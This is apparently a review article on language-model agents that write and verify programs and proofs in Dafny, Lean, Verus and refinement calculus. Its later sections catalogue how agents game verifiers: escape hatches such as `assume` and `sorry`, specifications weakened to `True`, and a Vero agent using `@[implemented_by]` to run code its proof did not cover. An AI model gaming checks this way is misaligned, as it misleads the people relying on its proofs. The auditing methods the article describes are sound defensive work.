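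3. If the verifier rejects the new text, discard it and score −1. Otherwise add it to the tree as a new node and score +1.
4. Pass the score back to every node above.

The choice in the first step depends on

```
priority = average score + p · c · √(log(visits to parent) / visits to node)
```

The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between them. Every node also has a "widen" option with a lower p. When the search selects it, the model writes another continuation from the same place. This lets the search use few tokens on easy steps and try many alternatives at hard ones.

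Rejecting a partial program early avoids wasting computation on finishing it, since nothing added later can repair it. A score of +1 is much weaker evidence, because a partial program can pass and still contain an error. For example, one test problem requires a function that removes additions of zero from an arithmetic expression, and a proof that this never changes the expression's value. A function that turned every expression into 0 would pass at first, and the error would only appear when the model tried to write the proof.

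Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared methods by the number of tokens generated, because one tree search uses far more tokens than one ordinary attempt. On 15 problems with a limit of 5,000 tokens, VerMCTS succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than repeatedly sampling whole programs. Showing the model its errors worked less well than sampling afresh, apparently because the model, a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, couldn't make much use of them.

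Two years later, Yao tested GPT-5.4 on 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. With the original five-round loop and no reasoning, the model solved 24.6%. Yao then turned reasoning on, kept the whole conversation from round to round, and let the model search Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, it solved 60.3% within ten model calls and 95.0% within fifty.

Yao compared this agent with two kinds of tree search. In the first, a parent agent suggests strategies, and several subagents each work on one for up to five turns. The parent can adopt a partial proof as the new starting point or go back to an earlier one. In the second, the nodes are whole conversations, including library searches and failed attempts, and the parent either resumes one or starts a new branch. Both searches use the parent's judgement instead of the numerical scores used in VerMCTS.

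| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Solved within 10 calls | Solved within 50 calls | Tokens per task at 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous conversation | 60.3% | 95.0% | 52,000 |
| Search over partial proofs | 43.7% | 67.8% | 75,000 |
| Search over conversations, new branches start empty | 55.8% | 81.8% | 57,000 |
| Search over conversations, new branches keep the history | 56.5% | 88.2% | 55,000 |

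Searching over partial proofs did badly because it discarded what earlier subagents had found, so new subagents had to find the same lemmas again. In the first round, they made 11.5 library searches per submitted proof, compared with 5.3 for the single agent. Preserving the history solved much of this problem, but the parent's decisions could still interrupt an attempt that was making progress.

Tree search had an early advantage on the hardest group, 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. Its final version led up to about 120,000 tokens per task, but ended up solving 72.6% of the tasks, against 87.1% for the single conversation. The single conversation had solved 20 tasks after 20 calls, then solved another 22 in the next ten. Yao suggests that anchoring may have kept it on poor strategies until then. If so, a prompt to reconsider might achieve much of what the tree does with less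 compute.

These results come from one benchmark that GPT-5.4 nearly saturates, so tree search may still help on harder problems. Tan combines a related approach, recursively splitting theorems, with training. For a strong model on tasks of this size, though, one long conversation with good tools is the better default.

### Coding agents and the experts who direct them

General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run this loop without a special framework. They edit files, run the verifier, read its errors and search libraries, and can divide a large proof among many files. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests Lean proofs in advanced mathematics rather than software, compared Claude Code with a simpler tool loop. On 18 of the 20 problems that only Claude Code solved, both followed the same mathematical plan, but the simpler loop stopped with one or two gaps left. Claude Code's median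 cost on those 20 problems was also lower, at $56 against $120, but because the comparison includes only problems it solved, it doesn't establish which is cheaper overall.

Large projects have still needed an expert. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, published by Galois in 2025, describes how a researcher at the verification company used Claude Code to formalise in Lean his own 2009 paper on concurrent programs. He had the agent write a plan, then worked through it in stages, with the theorem statements first and the proofs later. He wrote almost no Lean himself, but he chose each step, judged the result and got the agent moving again when it was stuck. When one of the basic types turned out to be wrong, the agent needed two tries and close supervision to replace it throughout the development.

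When he wrote the account, he had 2,535 lines of Lean and was about halfway through the plan. He thought the work had probably taken longer than doing it by hand, mainly because of a rare kind of mistake that raised no error. The agent would misunderstand a concept, write the misunderstanding into comments, and rely on those comments later. Only someone who understood the whole theory could find these mistakes.

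By late 2026 the expert's role had changed. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert directed parallel agents to move CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, from Rocq to Lean. The agents ran in Codex, first with GPT-5.6 Sol and later with GPT-6 Astra. In about six weeks they completed all 4,908 recorded proof obligations, in a development of nearly 392,000 lines. Of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents, 88.8% concerned workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction.

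The workflow automated much of the supervision that the expert at Galois had provided. Agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and other agents compared these with the Rocq source before the main proof effort began. The first comparison found 1,091 theorems whose statements had become simply `True`. Lean had accepted all of them, but proving them would have been trivial and worthless. Agents then worked on up to four related proofs at a time, with a limited number of attempts, and retried the failures one by one. When the expert stopped this automatic stage, 471 obligations remained. He finished them in guided sessions, where the agents still found the proofs but he chose the files, allowed longer timeouts and started new conversations when old ones grew long.

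The two projects differed in their starting points as well as their models. The agents porting CompCert had a correct design and a complete Rocq proof to follow, while the Galois project started from a paper. The port also used at least 83.5 billion tokens, most of them cached input. The port shows that an expert no longer needs to supply proof ideas when a good proof already exists, but not that agents can design such a proof themselves.

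*Assuming You Knew* (2026) is closer to the Galois case. An experienced Rocq user had Claude Code formalise his paper on information security, starting from a nearly empty file. The agent built substantial supporting theory and did the routine proofs on its own. But attempting one of the main theorems exposed a flawed definition, and the author sketched a proof himself to work out what it required. Agents have taken over most of the proof writing since 2025, but new theory still depends on someone who can recognise a bad definition.

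### How the loop goes wrong

Most failed runs end with an incomplete proof rather than a clear error. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) classified 2,068 failed attempts to prove properties of system designs written in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. In 1,455, the proof was incomplete, usually because the agent hadn't found a strong enough invariant or hadn't connected its lemmas to the goal. In another 537, the agent had handed the whole theorem to an automatic prover without breaking it down, often after its own proof had stalled. Only 21 ended in a timeout and 15 in a changed task. These counts cover only final submissions, so they leave out errors the agents fixed along the way.

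The model can get stuck making small variations on one idea while the same error returns every round. This was fairly common at Galois, especially after changes to a basic type that affected many files. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), an account of a project in mathematical physics, describes the same problem. An automatic loop ran for 122 cycles and was useful for tedious work, but the main breakthroughs came in sessions with a person. A fresh conversation or a different strategy is more likely to help than another round. AutoVerus deletes an invariant or assertion that it repeatedly fails to repair, which works only if the proof doesn't need it.

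When the solver times out, raising the limit often just makes each round slower. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent working in Verus still got timeouts with higher limits and completed the proof by splitting the goal into smaller ones.

The verifier may accept a file in which the model has changed the specification, so the loop has to compare the specification with the original even when the proof passes. AxDafny's automatic check requires every original clause to be present, but this would still allow the model to add a precondition that excludes difficult inputs, which the reviewer model would have to detect. Ma and colleagues avoid this by requiring an exact match.

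If a lemma is false, every attempt to prove it fails, and the errors look much like those for a lemma that is true but hard. In the cryptography project, one run stopped with 47 unproved claims. At least two were impossible to prove because the agent had written false specifications for internal functions and the rules didn't allow it to change them. One specification failed on x = 0, y = p + 1 because its precondition didn't require the numbers to be in standard form. The team then let the agent correct specifications it had written itself, but kept the public contracts and the executable code fixed.

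People can also introduce false assumptions. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes an assumption from an older proof about a verified garbage collector that became invalid when the collector began to support data that programs can modify.

The best way to tell whether a theorem is false or just hard to prove is to look for a counterexample. During the CompCert port, agents failed to prove a theorem about floating-point numbers, then proved that it was false for a format with precision 2 and maximum exponent 1. The original theorem excluded such formats, but the translation omitted that condition. Wang and colleagues let agents reopen a theorem statement when they had such evidence, but not merely because a proof had stalled.

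## Deriving a program from its specification instead of verifying it afterwards

A repair loop starts with a complete program and then tries to prove it correct. An older method starts with the specification and turns it into a program through small steps that each preserve correctness. The finished program needs no separate proof because the author has already proved every step.

*Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) contrasts deriving a program with the reverse process. A derivation is correct at every step and gradually becomes executable, while the reverse process starts with an executable program and gradually makes it correct. This works only if the program's author knows how to make it more correct. In a repair loop, that knowledge has to come from the errors the verifier reports, which are an imperfect guide.

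### Refinement calculus

Refinement calculus puts specifications and code in one language. The specification statement `r : [pre, post]` means "change only `r`, and if `pre` is true beforehand, make `post` true". The program's author replaces these statements with other statements or with code until only code is left. The notation S ⊑ T, read "T refines S", means that T can safely replace S.

Refinement is transitive, so a chain of valid refinement steps leads to a program that meets the original specification. It is also monotonic, so refining one part of a program is sound wherever that part appears. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) credits monotonicity with making the method scale.

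Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, set out the main laws, slightly simplified here:

| Law | Specification | Replacement | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | `x : [pre, post]` | Do nothing | `pre` implies `post` |
| Assignment | `x : [pre, post]` | `x := E` | `pre` implies `post` with E in place of x |
| Sequence | `x : [pre, post]` | `x : [pre, mid]; x : [mid, post]` | None |
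| Alternation | `x : [pre, post]` | `if G` then `x : [pre and G, post]`, else `x : [pre and not G, post]` | None |
| Iteration | `x : [inv, inv and not G]` | `while G do x : [inv and G, inv and 0 ≤ V < V₀]` | None |

In the last law, `inv` is the loop invariant, V is an integer that measures the work left, and V₀ is its value at the start of the pass.

### Deriving the integer square root

The integer square root of n is the largest r whose square is at most n, so for n = 10 it is 3. With n and r both natural numbers, a derivation takes four steps:

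```
        r : [true, r² ≤ n and n < (r+1)²]

⊑ (1)   r : [true, r² ≤ n];
        r : [r² ≤ n, r² ≤ n and n < (r+1)²]

⊑ (2)   r := 0;
        r : [r² ≤ n, r² ≤ n and n < (r+1)²]

⊑ (3)   r := 0;
        while (r+1)² ≤ n do
            r : [r² ≤ n and (r+1)² ≤ n, r² ≤ n and 0 ≤ n−r < n−r₀]

⊑ (4)   r := 0;
        while (r+1)² ≤ n do
            r := r + 1
```

1. The sequence law splits the task at the midpoint r² ≤ n, which is half of the postcondition. It has no condition to prove.
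2. The assignment law requires 0² ≤ n, which is true of every natural number.
3. The iteration law applies because the remaining specification already has the right form. Its invariant is r² ≤ n, and `n < (r+1)²` is the negation of the loop condition.
4. The assignment law requires (r+1)² ≤ n, which is the loop condition, and 0 ≤ n−(r+1) < n−r. The difference can't be negative, because r+1 ≤ (r+1)² ≤ n, and it shrinks by one.

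Dafny would generate essentially these conditions for the finished program, but in a derivation the author encounters them earlier. The invariant comes before the loop body and determines what the body must achieve, whereas someone annotating a finished loop has to work the invariant out from the code.

The laws don't guarantee that a derivation will succeed. The sequence law would also allow the midpoint (r+1)² ≤ n, but no r satisfies that when n is 0, so the programmer would eventually get stuck and have to go back. The laws also don't guarantee a fast program. This one needs a million passes when n is 10¹². Adding a variable q at the first step leads to a program that keeps r² ≤ n < q² true and halves the gap between r and q until q = r+1, which takes about 40 passes for the same n. That program starts with q := n+1 because q := n would violate n < q² when n is 0 or 1.

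GPT-4 made almost the same mistake when Cai and colleagues had it write a square-root program for real numbers. It used N as the upper bound, which is too small when N is below 1. After a prompt that pointed this out, it wrote a new program that could loop forever because of rounding.

### Synthesis tools that search for the steps

Deductive synthesis chooses the derivation steps by automated search. *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types* (Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama, 2015) presents Synquid, which takes its specification as a refinement type, an ordinary type with a logical condition attached. For example, the type can specify a function that takes a natural number n and a value x and returns a list of length n. This type doesn't explicitly require every element to be x, but the function must work for elements of any type, so x is the only value it can put in the list.

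Synquid first tries the empty list, infers that it has the right length only if n ≤ 0, and makes that case a branch. For n > 0, it tries a recursive call. The call's first argument must be at least 0 and less than n so that the recursion ends. Synquid therefore rejects n and n+1 without building the rest of the branch, and eventually finds n−1.

Synquid solved all 64 test problems, including five sorting algorithms, and took more than five seconds on only seven. But the programs were small. Insertion into a red-black tree had 69 syntax nodes (roughly, operators, names and constants), and the largest function had 246. Synquid tries every expression up to a depth limit, so the search grows very quickly with program size. Its conditions must also be written in a logic that a solver can always decide, and the user supplies the helper functions it may call.

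*Structuring the Synthesis of Heap-Manipulating Programs* (2018) describes SuSLik, which applied the same idea to C-like programs that rearrange linked structures in memory. A follow-up paper, *Concise Read-Only Specifications for Better Synthesis of Programs with Pointers* (2020), acknowledges that a complete specification can be as hard to write as the program itself. Specifications also had to change whenever the memory layout did. Young, Yang and Sergey removed this need in *Higher-Order Specifications for Deductive Synthesis of Programs with Pointers* (2024) by adding a front end whose specifications resemble ordinary functional programs.

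Such tools performed well against language models within their own domains in 2025. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared four of the tools with GPT-5, which had one attempt per problem, and with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which retried without feedback until time ran out.

| Problem | Number | Specialised tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers that react to inputs over time | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 |
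| Expressions within a given grammar | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 |

The tools were also usually faster, even though they ran on much cheaper hardware. Current models would probably do better than GPT-5 did, especially with more than one attempt. Each tool accepts only one narrow kind of problem, which is a more lasting weakness.

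### Models that propose steps for a prover to check

A model can replace the exhaustive search by guessing a promising step, while a prover checks the law's condition.

Cai and colleagues built LLM4PR on this principle. GPT-4 receives the current specification, picks a law and writes the code or formula it needs. The tool derives the law's condition and sends it to automatic provers. If the proof succeeds, the tool computes the next specification; otherwise, it sends GPT-4 the error and any counterexample. After several failures, the tool backs up one step and has the model choose another law. The prompt can leave out earlier steps because the current specification contains all the information needed for the next step.

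The team tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and could formalise 157 of them. The last column uses a version of the benchmark with about 80 times as many tests.

| Method | Problems | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain-language description | 164 | 145 | 128 |
| GPT-4, description and formal specification | 157 | 148 | 142 |
| LLM4PR | 157 | 150 | 150 |

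LLM4PR's score did not drop on the harder tests, as expected of verified code. But most of its improvement over plain GPT-4 came from supplying a formal specification. Refinement can't explain all of the rest, because LLM4PR used a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on worked derivations. It also accepted some loops without a proof that they terminate. *Automated program refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a successor, Refine4LLM, can learn new refinement laws as it works.

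Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues, in *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, gave the model a smaller role. A person had already chosen the laws, invariants and midpoints for 15 Java methods, such as one that finds the position of an array's largest element. The model only had to fill the 57 remaining gaps with assignments or method calls, which the KeY verifier then checked. Each model tried every gap ten times, without feedback. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 79% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72%, Grok 4.3 in 69% and GPT-5.5 in 67%. A conventional synthesis tool filled only 6 of the 57 gaps because it couldn't change arrays or call methods.

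Incorrect code caused fewer than half of the 643 failed runs. In 261 runs the model returned nothing, and in another 87 the code was correct but KeY couldn't handle its recursion. Most gaps succeeded in all ten runs or failed in all ten, so repeating the prompt would have helped little. Switching models might have helped more, since Claude failed every attempt at two list methods that Gemini completed every time.

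Other work extends the approach beyond single functions. *Event-B Agent* (2026) has a model build a system design in levels, with proofs that each level refines the one above. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) applies stepwise refinement to hardware.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and choosing among them. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for any token that would make the text invalid, so the model chooses among the rest. If the constraint is a grammar, the output always parses. A type checker can also block an undeclared variable, or a string where the program needs a number, though it must work out whether an unfinished expression could still become well typed.

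The failures in the study by Egolf and colleagues show roughly how much constrained decoding could help. On the protocol problems, about 30% of Qwen's failed answers broke the required grammar, and nearly all the others obeyed it but were wrong. GPT-5 never broke that grammar, so enforcing it would not have helped. But when GPT-5 wrote controllers in a low-level circuit format, 145 of its 343 answers had syntax errors and only 48 were well-formed but wrong. Constrained decoding is therefore most useful for formats the model knows poorly. Verus may be one of these, given how long syntax errors persisted there in *AlgoVeri*.

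Full correctness is much harder to enforce this way. In the square-root program, `r := 0` and `r := n` are both well typed, and it takes a proof to tell them apart. Ideally, the constraint would block any token after which no correct program is possible, but no algorithm can decide that in general. Running the verifier on partial programs, as VerMCTS does, catches some errors early but misses others. Refinement comes closer to the ideal because it gives each unfinished part its own specification. At the second step above, the prover can reject `r := n` before the loop is written. Because the check applies to whole statements rather than single tokens, it also works with closed models whose token probabilities users can't change.

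### Verifying in Dafny and delivering Python or Rust

Few developers want their final program in Dafny, so Li and colleagues (2025) used it as an intermediate language. The model writes Dafny, the verifier checks it, and Dafny's compiler translates it into Python. The user works with natural language and Python and doesn't have to see the proof.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced this pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7. The example in the pipeline's prompt is a method with no postcondition, followed by test cases written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs, so passing the verifier is usually weak evidence of what the function computes, as the paper's audit confirmed.

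The weakness comes from how the prompt handles specifications, not from the intermediate language. Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, VCG, uses separate agents to plan components, specify them, implement them and prove them correct. Dafny then compiles the result to Python or Rust. VCG rejects any component that has no postcondition referring to a definition in the specification file.

This approach lets the model work in a language in which it verifies code comparatively well, but the guarantee then depends on the compiler being correct. In the reproduction of Li and colleagues' pipeline, about 2% of the programs that Dafny accepted on the largest benchmark failed to compile to Python. The output can also be slow, as the AxDafny results showed. The proof no longer applies if someone edits the Python directly, so changes have to be made in the Dafny version.

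### Equivalent programs that differ in how easily they verify

An author who plans to prove a program afterwards can still choose one that will be easy to prove, as agents have done in Vero, a test of verified programming. SynVer, the system Mukherjee and Delaware (2024) present in *Towards Automated Verification of LLM-Synthesized C Programs*, enforces this by rejecting C programs that contain loops or new helper functions. To join two linked lists, a loop walks to the end of the first, and its invariant must describe the part already visited, the part ahead and the second list. A recursive version needs no invariant, but deep recursion in C can exhaust the stack on a long list. *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs*, by Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware, describes a later version of SynVer that adds a second model to help with the proof.

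Yu and Martins designed the 292 programs in *Diversifying to Verify* (July 2026) to measure this effect. For each of 73 programming tasks, they fixed the specification for each data type, then had a model write four versions, one for each combination of arrays or lists with recursion or loops.

| Version | Verified at first, of 73 | Verified after two repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Array, recursive | 28 | 44 |
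| Array, loop | 21 | 35 |
| List, recursive | 30 | 40 |
| List, loop | 17 | 35 |

Repair narrowed but didn't close the gap between recursion and loops. One task was to find the greatest distance between two positions in a pair of sorted arrays, subject to a condition on their values. Both array versions verified immediately, and both list versions needed two repairs.

At least one of the four versions verified for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for recursive array programs alone. That is a modest gain for generating four times as many programs, and some of it may come from having four attempts rather than from using different structures. Yu and Martins didn't test this by trying four recursive array programs per task. For 48 tasks, either all four versions verified or none did, so the choice of structure made no difference. Trying a second structure makes most sense after repair has stalled on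 the first.

### Which order has worked better

Language models have a stronger record of writing a program first and proving it afterwards than of deriving it from its specification. The large results so far, such as the TLS implementation in F* and the CompCert port, came from agents that wrote substantial pieces and then repaired them. The refinement experiments mostly cover functions of a few lines. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches using the same current model, specifications and budget, so the difference may partly reflect how much effort has gone into each.

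There are reasons to expect models to do better when they write a whole program and then verify it than when they derive it from its specification. Models have seen far more complete programs than formal derivations. Verifiers already report which condition failed, which provides much of the local feedback that refinement offers. A model working on the whole program can also change its algorithm when a proof gets difficult, whereas in a derivation it has to go back and undo earlier steps. Yao's result that one long conversation beat a search over partial proofs also suggests this.

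Specialised synthesis is still better for problems that fit an existing tool, especially controllers. Refinement is most promising where a wrong early decision would take a lot of work to fix, as in a system design with several levels. Its main practice is also easy to adopt in ordinary vericoding, by having the model write the invariant before the loop.

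## Checking an accepted proof for empty specifications and skipped steps

However an author arrives at a program, the evidence that it is correct usually comes down to a message that the verifier found no errors. Dafny gives that message for this version of `Largest`:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= best
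  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == best
{
  best := 0;
  assume {:axiom} false;
}
```

The method returns 0 for every array. The `assume` line makes Dafny treat `false` as a fact, and both postconditions follow from it. Someone auditing a "verified" program has to look for skipped steps like this one and for specifications that leave nothing to prove.

### Escape hatches and how to find them

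*TLA-Verus* (2026) explains that escape hatches in Verus let an author state what the proof assumes about hardware and libraries. But a model that can't finish a proof can use the same features to skip it.

| What goes unproved | Dafny | Verus | Lean | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | `assume`, `expect` | `assume(...)`, `admit()` | `sorry` | Search the parsed code; in Lean, print the theorem's axioms |
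| A whole lemma | `{:axiom}` | `axiom fn` | `axiom` | The same |
| A calculation | | | `native_decide` | Print the theorem's axioms |
| A function's body, or the code that runs in its place | `{:verify false}`, `{:extern}` | `external_body` | `@[implemented_by]`, `@[extern]` | Search for the attribute |
| Termination | `decreases *` | `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | `partial` | Search for the keyword or attribute |

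A plain text search can miss some of these escape hatches. In Verus, a model can import `admit` under another name, such as `shh`, or hide `assume(false)` inside a macro, and Verus will still report no errors. A tool that only confirms that the program and specification are unchanged will miss them too. *TLA-Verus* uses such a tool, which ignores the contents of proofs so that the agent can prove lemmas in any way. It therefore also uses a separate check that rejects any escape hatch that wasn't in the original file.

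Lean makes this part of the audit easier by tracking the axioms behind every theorem. The command `#print axioms largest_correct` should list only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. A `sorry` appears as `sorryAx`, even if it is in a lemma several files away. The check marks in Lean's editor would not reveal that `sorry`, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` does a similar job, F* can report every `assume` and `admit`, and `dafny audit` lists the assumptions in a Dafny program.

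The tactic `native_decide` proves a claim by compiling and running code instead of giving the kernel a proof. This adds Lean's whole compiler to the trusted base. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) notes that compiler bugs and replaced code have both led to `native_decide` proofs of `False`.

Turning off the termination check is dangerous because a loop that never ends satisfies any postcondition. Dafny allows `decreases *` on a loop only if the method's header has it too, so an agent that can't edit the header can't add it to a loop. Lean's `partial` is less dangerous because no theorem can depend on the body of a function marked that way.

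### Testing for empty claims

A proof can be complete and still establish nothing. For `Largest`, this could happen in three ways:

| Empty claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | Both `ensures` lines are missing | Count the postconditions |
| A postcondition that is always true | `ensures MaxCorrect(a[..], best)`, where `MaxCorrect` always returns `true` | Try to prove it for every possible input and output |
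| Contradictory preconditions | `a[i] < a[j]` for all positions `i` and `j` | Try to prove `false` from the preconditions |

The last example is an easy mistake to make when an author wants the elements in increasing order but forgets to require `i < j`. When `i` and `j` are both 0, the condition becomes `a[0] < a[0]`, so no non-empty array satisfies it. To test for this, the auditor writes a lemma with the same preconditions and the postcondition `false`. If Dafny proves the lemma, the method has no valid inputs. If Dafny fails, the preconditions may still be contradictory, since the solver might need a hint that mentions `a[0]`. The auditor can rule out a contradiction by finding one concrete input that meets all the preconditions.

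The same test works inside a method. If `assert false` verifies at the end of the body, then either no run can reach that point or the facts available there contradict each other, as they do in the version above. Dafny also has an option that warns when a proof relies on contradictory assumptions.

This test doesn't catch an assumption that is true; only a search for `assume` finds it. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model-written function that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The code returns `false` as soon as it finds a number that is too large. After the loop, the model wrote an `assume` stating that all the numbers are below the threshold. The statement is true at that point, so it causes no contradiction, but the model skipped the loop invariant that would have proved it.

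Ammanamanchi and colleagues automated several such tests for Lean and ran them on 13 versions of five mathematical benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. They found 398 defects that Lean could certify, such as false theorems and contradictory hypotheses, though this count includes some defects that recur across versions. In one problem, a hypothesis required that a word not be periodic for any smaller period. The formal definition made periodicity trivially provable, so the hypotheses contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them.

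A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whole software repositories in Lean, let agents submit a proof that no implementation could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradicted one another even though each could be satisfied alone. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

None of these tests catches a specification that is weak but not empty. For example, if `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result is at least 0, it isn't empty because it rejects −1, but a method that always returns 0 satisfies it. Replacing the program's body with a constant and rerunning the verifier would expose this case. Running the postcondition on known wrong outputs, as Post2Exe does, catches more weak specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful vericoding results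 by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

### The audit in *Verified but Vacuous*

Vempaty and colleagues measured how far a high acceptance rate can be from a meaningful guarantee. They took ten samples per problem from their reproduction of Li and colleagues' Dafny-to-Python pipeline and checked each program at three levels:

1. Dafny accepts the program.
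2. The accepted program has at least one postcondition.
3. At least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function defined in the specification.

The Level 3 rule, which they call the ensures-binding gate, only inspects the parsed code and takes less than ten milliseconds. Converted from percentages where necessary, the results were:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
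| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1: accepted by Dafny | 1,625 | 2,217 | 9,731 |
| Level 2: any postcondition | 86 | 213 | 1,058 |
| Level 3: postcondition tied to the specification | about 31 | about 60 | about 224 |

On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 5.3% had a postcondition and 1.9% had one that referred to the specification. For the 1,539 accepted programs without a postcondition, Dafny had proved things like termination, but nothing general about the result.

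Most of the programs were nevertheless right, since 1,519 of the 1,640 passed HumanEval's standard tests, but the proofs added little evidence of that. The model was imitating an example in its prompt that had no postcondition, and Vempaty and colleagues don't describe this as cheating. They blame the practice of reporting a proof's acceptance as if it measured correctness.

Level 3 is a less reliable test. The correct version of `Largest` would fail it because its postconditions determine the answer completely but don't name a predicate. A postcondition that names a predicate which always returns `true` would pass. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference doesn't prove a specification is empty. About 55 of the 86 HumanEval programs with a postcondition fell short of Level 3, and some may have had good specifications. The drop from 1,625 to 86 is therefore more informative than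 the drop from 86 to 31.

The study's own pipeline, VCG, now enforces the Level 3 rule, after a pre-launch audit found that about 27% of its accepted components broke it. With the rule in force, some fully verified programs still failed hidden tests after Dafny compiled them to Rust. This happened to 124 of 1,080 programs (11.5%) on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Incomplete specifications, faulty translation to Rust or faulty tests could explain these failures, and the study doesn't separate the causes.

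On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs passed the tests, but only 535 of them also passed the benchmark's checks of the precondition and postcondition.

### Vero's safeguards

An audit is simpler if the agent could never change what it had to prove. In Vero, agents must implement and prove Lean versions of 43 repositories, with 2,705 specifications in total. The grader has three layers of protection.

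Like the repair loop that Bursuc and colleagues used, it begins with a clean copy and inserts only the text that the agent wrote between certain markers. This also undoes any change to a helper function and restores any deleted theorem. An answer could still get around this by opening a comment in one inserted passage and closing it in the next, which would turn the specification between them into a comment. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated this trick in their benchmark but never saw a model use it.

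The grader then prints the axioms behind each theorem and allows only Lean's three standard ones, plus any that the benchmark's curators have approved for that repository. This check rejected 368 results, mostly because of `native_decide`. For example, GPT-5.5 used it to show that each of the 58 characters in an encoding converts to a number and back. The claim is true and running all 58 cases is a sensible way to check it, but the kernel never checked a proof of it. In that run, 28 of the repository's 53 specifications failed for this reason.

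The last layer looks for definitions that change what a theorem means without adding an axiom. An agent could, for instance, redefine "less than or equal to" for floating-point numbers so that it is always true:

```lean
instance : LE Float := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

A specification that uses this comparison is then provable no matter what the program computes. Rules flag suspicious definitions of this kind, and a language model judges the unclear cases.

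While Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark, the agent was given the task of finding the minimum cost of a path through a network. It defined its function as "the minimum cost, if there is one", which makes the proof of optimality almost automatic but gives the computer nothing to run. It then used `@[implemented_by]` to run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm instead.

The proof did not apply to the algorithm that ran. Testing didn't reveal this, because the program agreed with the reference on all 20,440 networks the team generated. A stronger specification wouldn't have helped either, because the function was defined as whatever satisfied the specification. The grader now voids any run that uses this attribute in an implementation file.

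### Four questions about Lean code written by AI

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code, raised the same problem for mathematicians. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) proposes four questions to ask of any Lean repository, particularly one that AI has written:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
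3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Answering the first question takes a reader who knows both Lean and the subject. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

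Compiling a proof can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena Project's author could compile it only after borrowing a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The build should run in a sandbox, because Lean code can do anything on the computer while it compiles, including delete files.

For the third question, Lean has a tool called `comparator`. The auditor writes a trusted file that contains the theorem's statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The tool builds the submission in a sandbox and checks that its statement and every definition the statement depends on match the trusted file. It also rejects unapproved axioms. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends `comparator` for both. The tool can't check whether the trusted statement is the right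 one.

The fourth question seemed far-fetched until July 2026, when a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it relied on a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug that the current version had already fixed.

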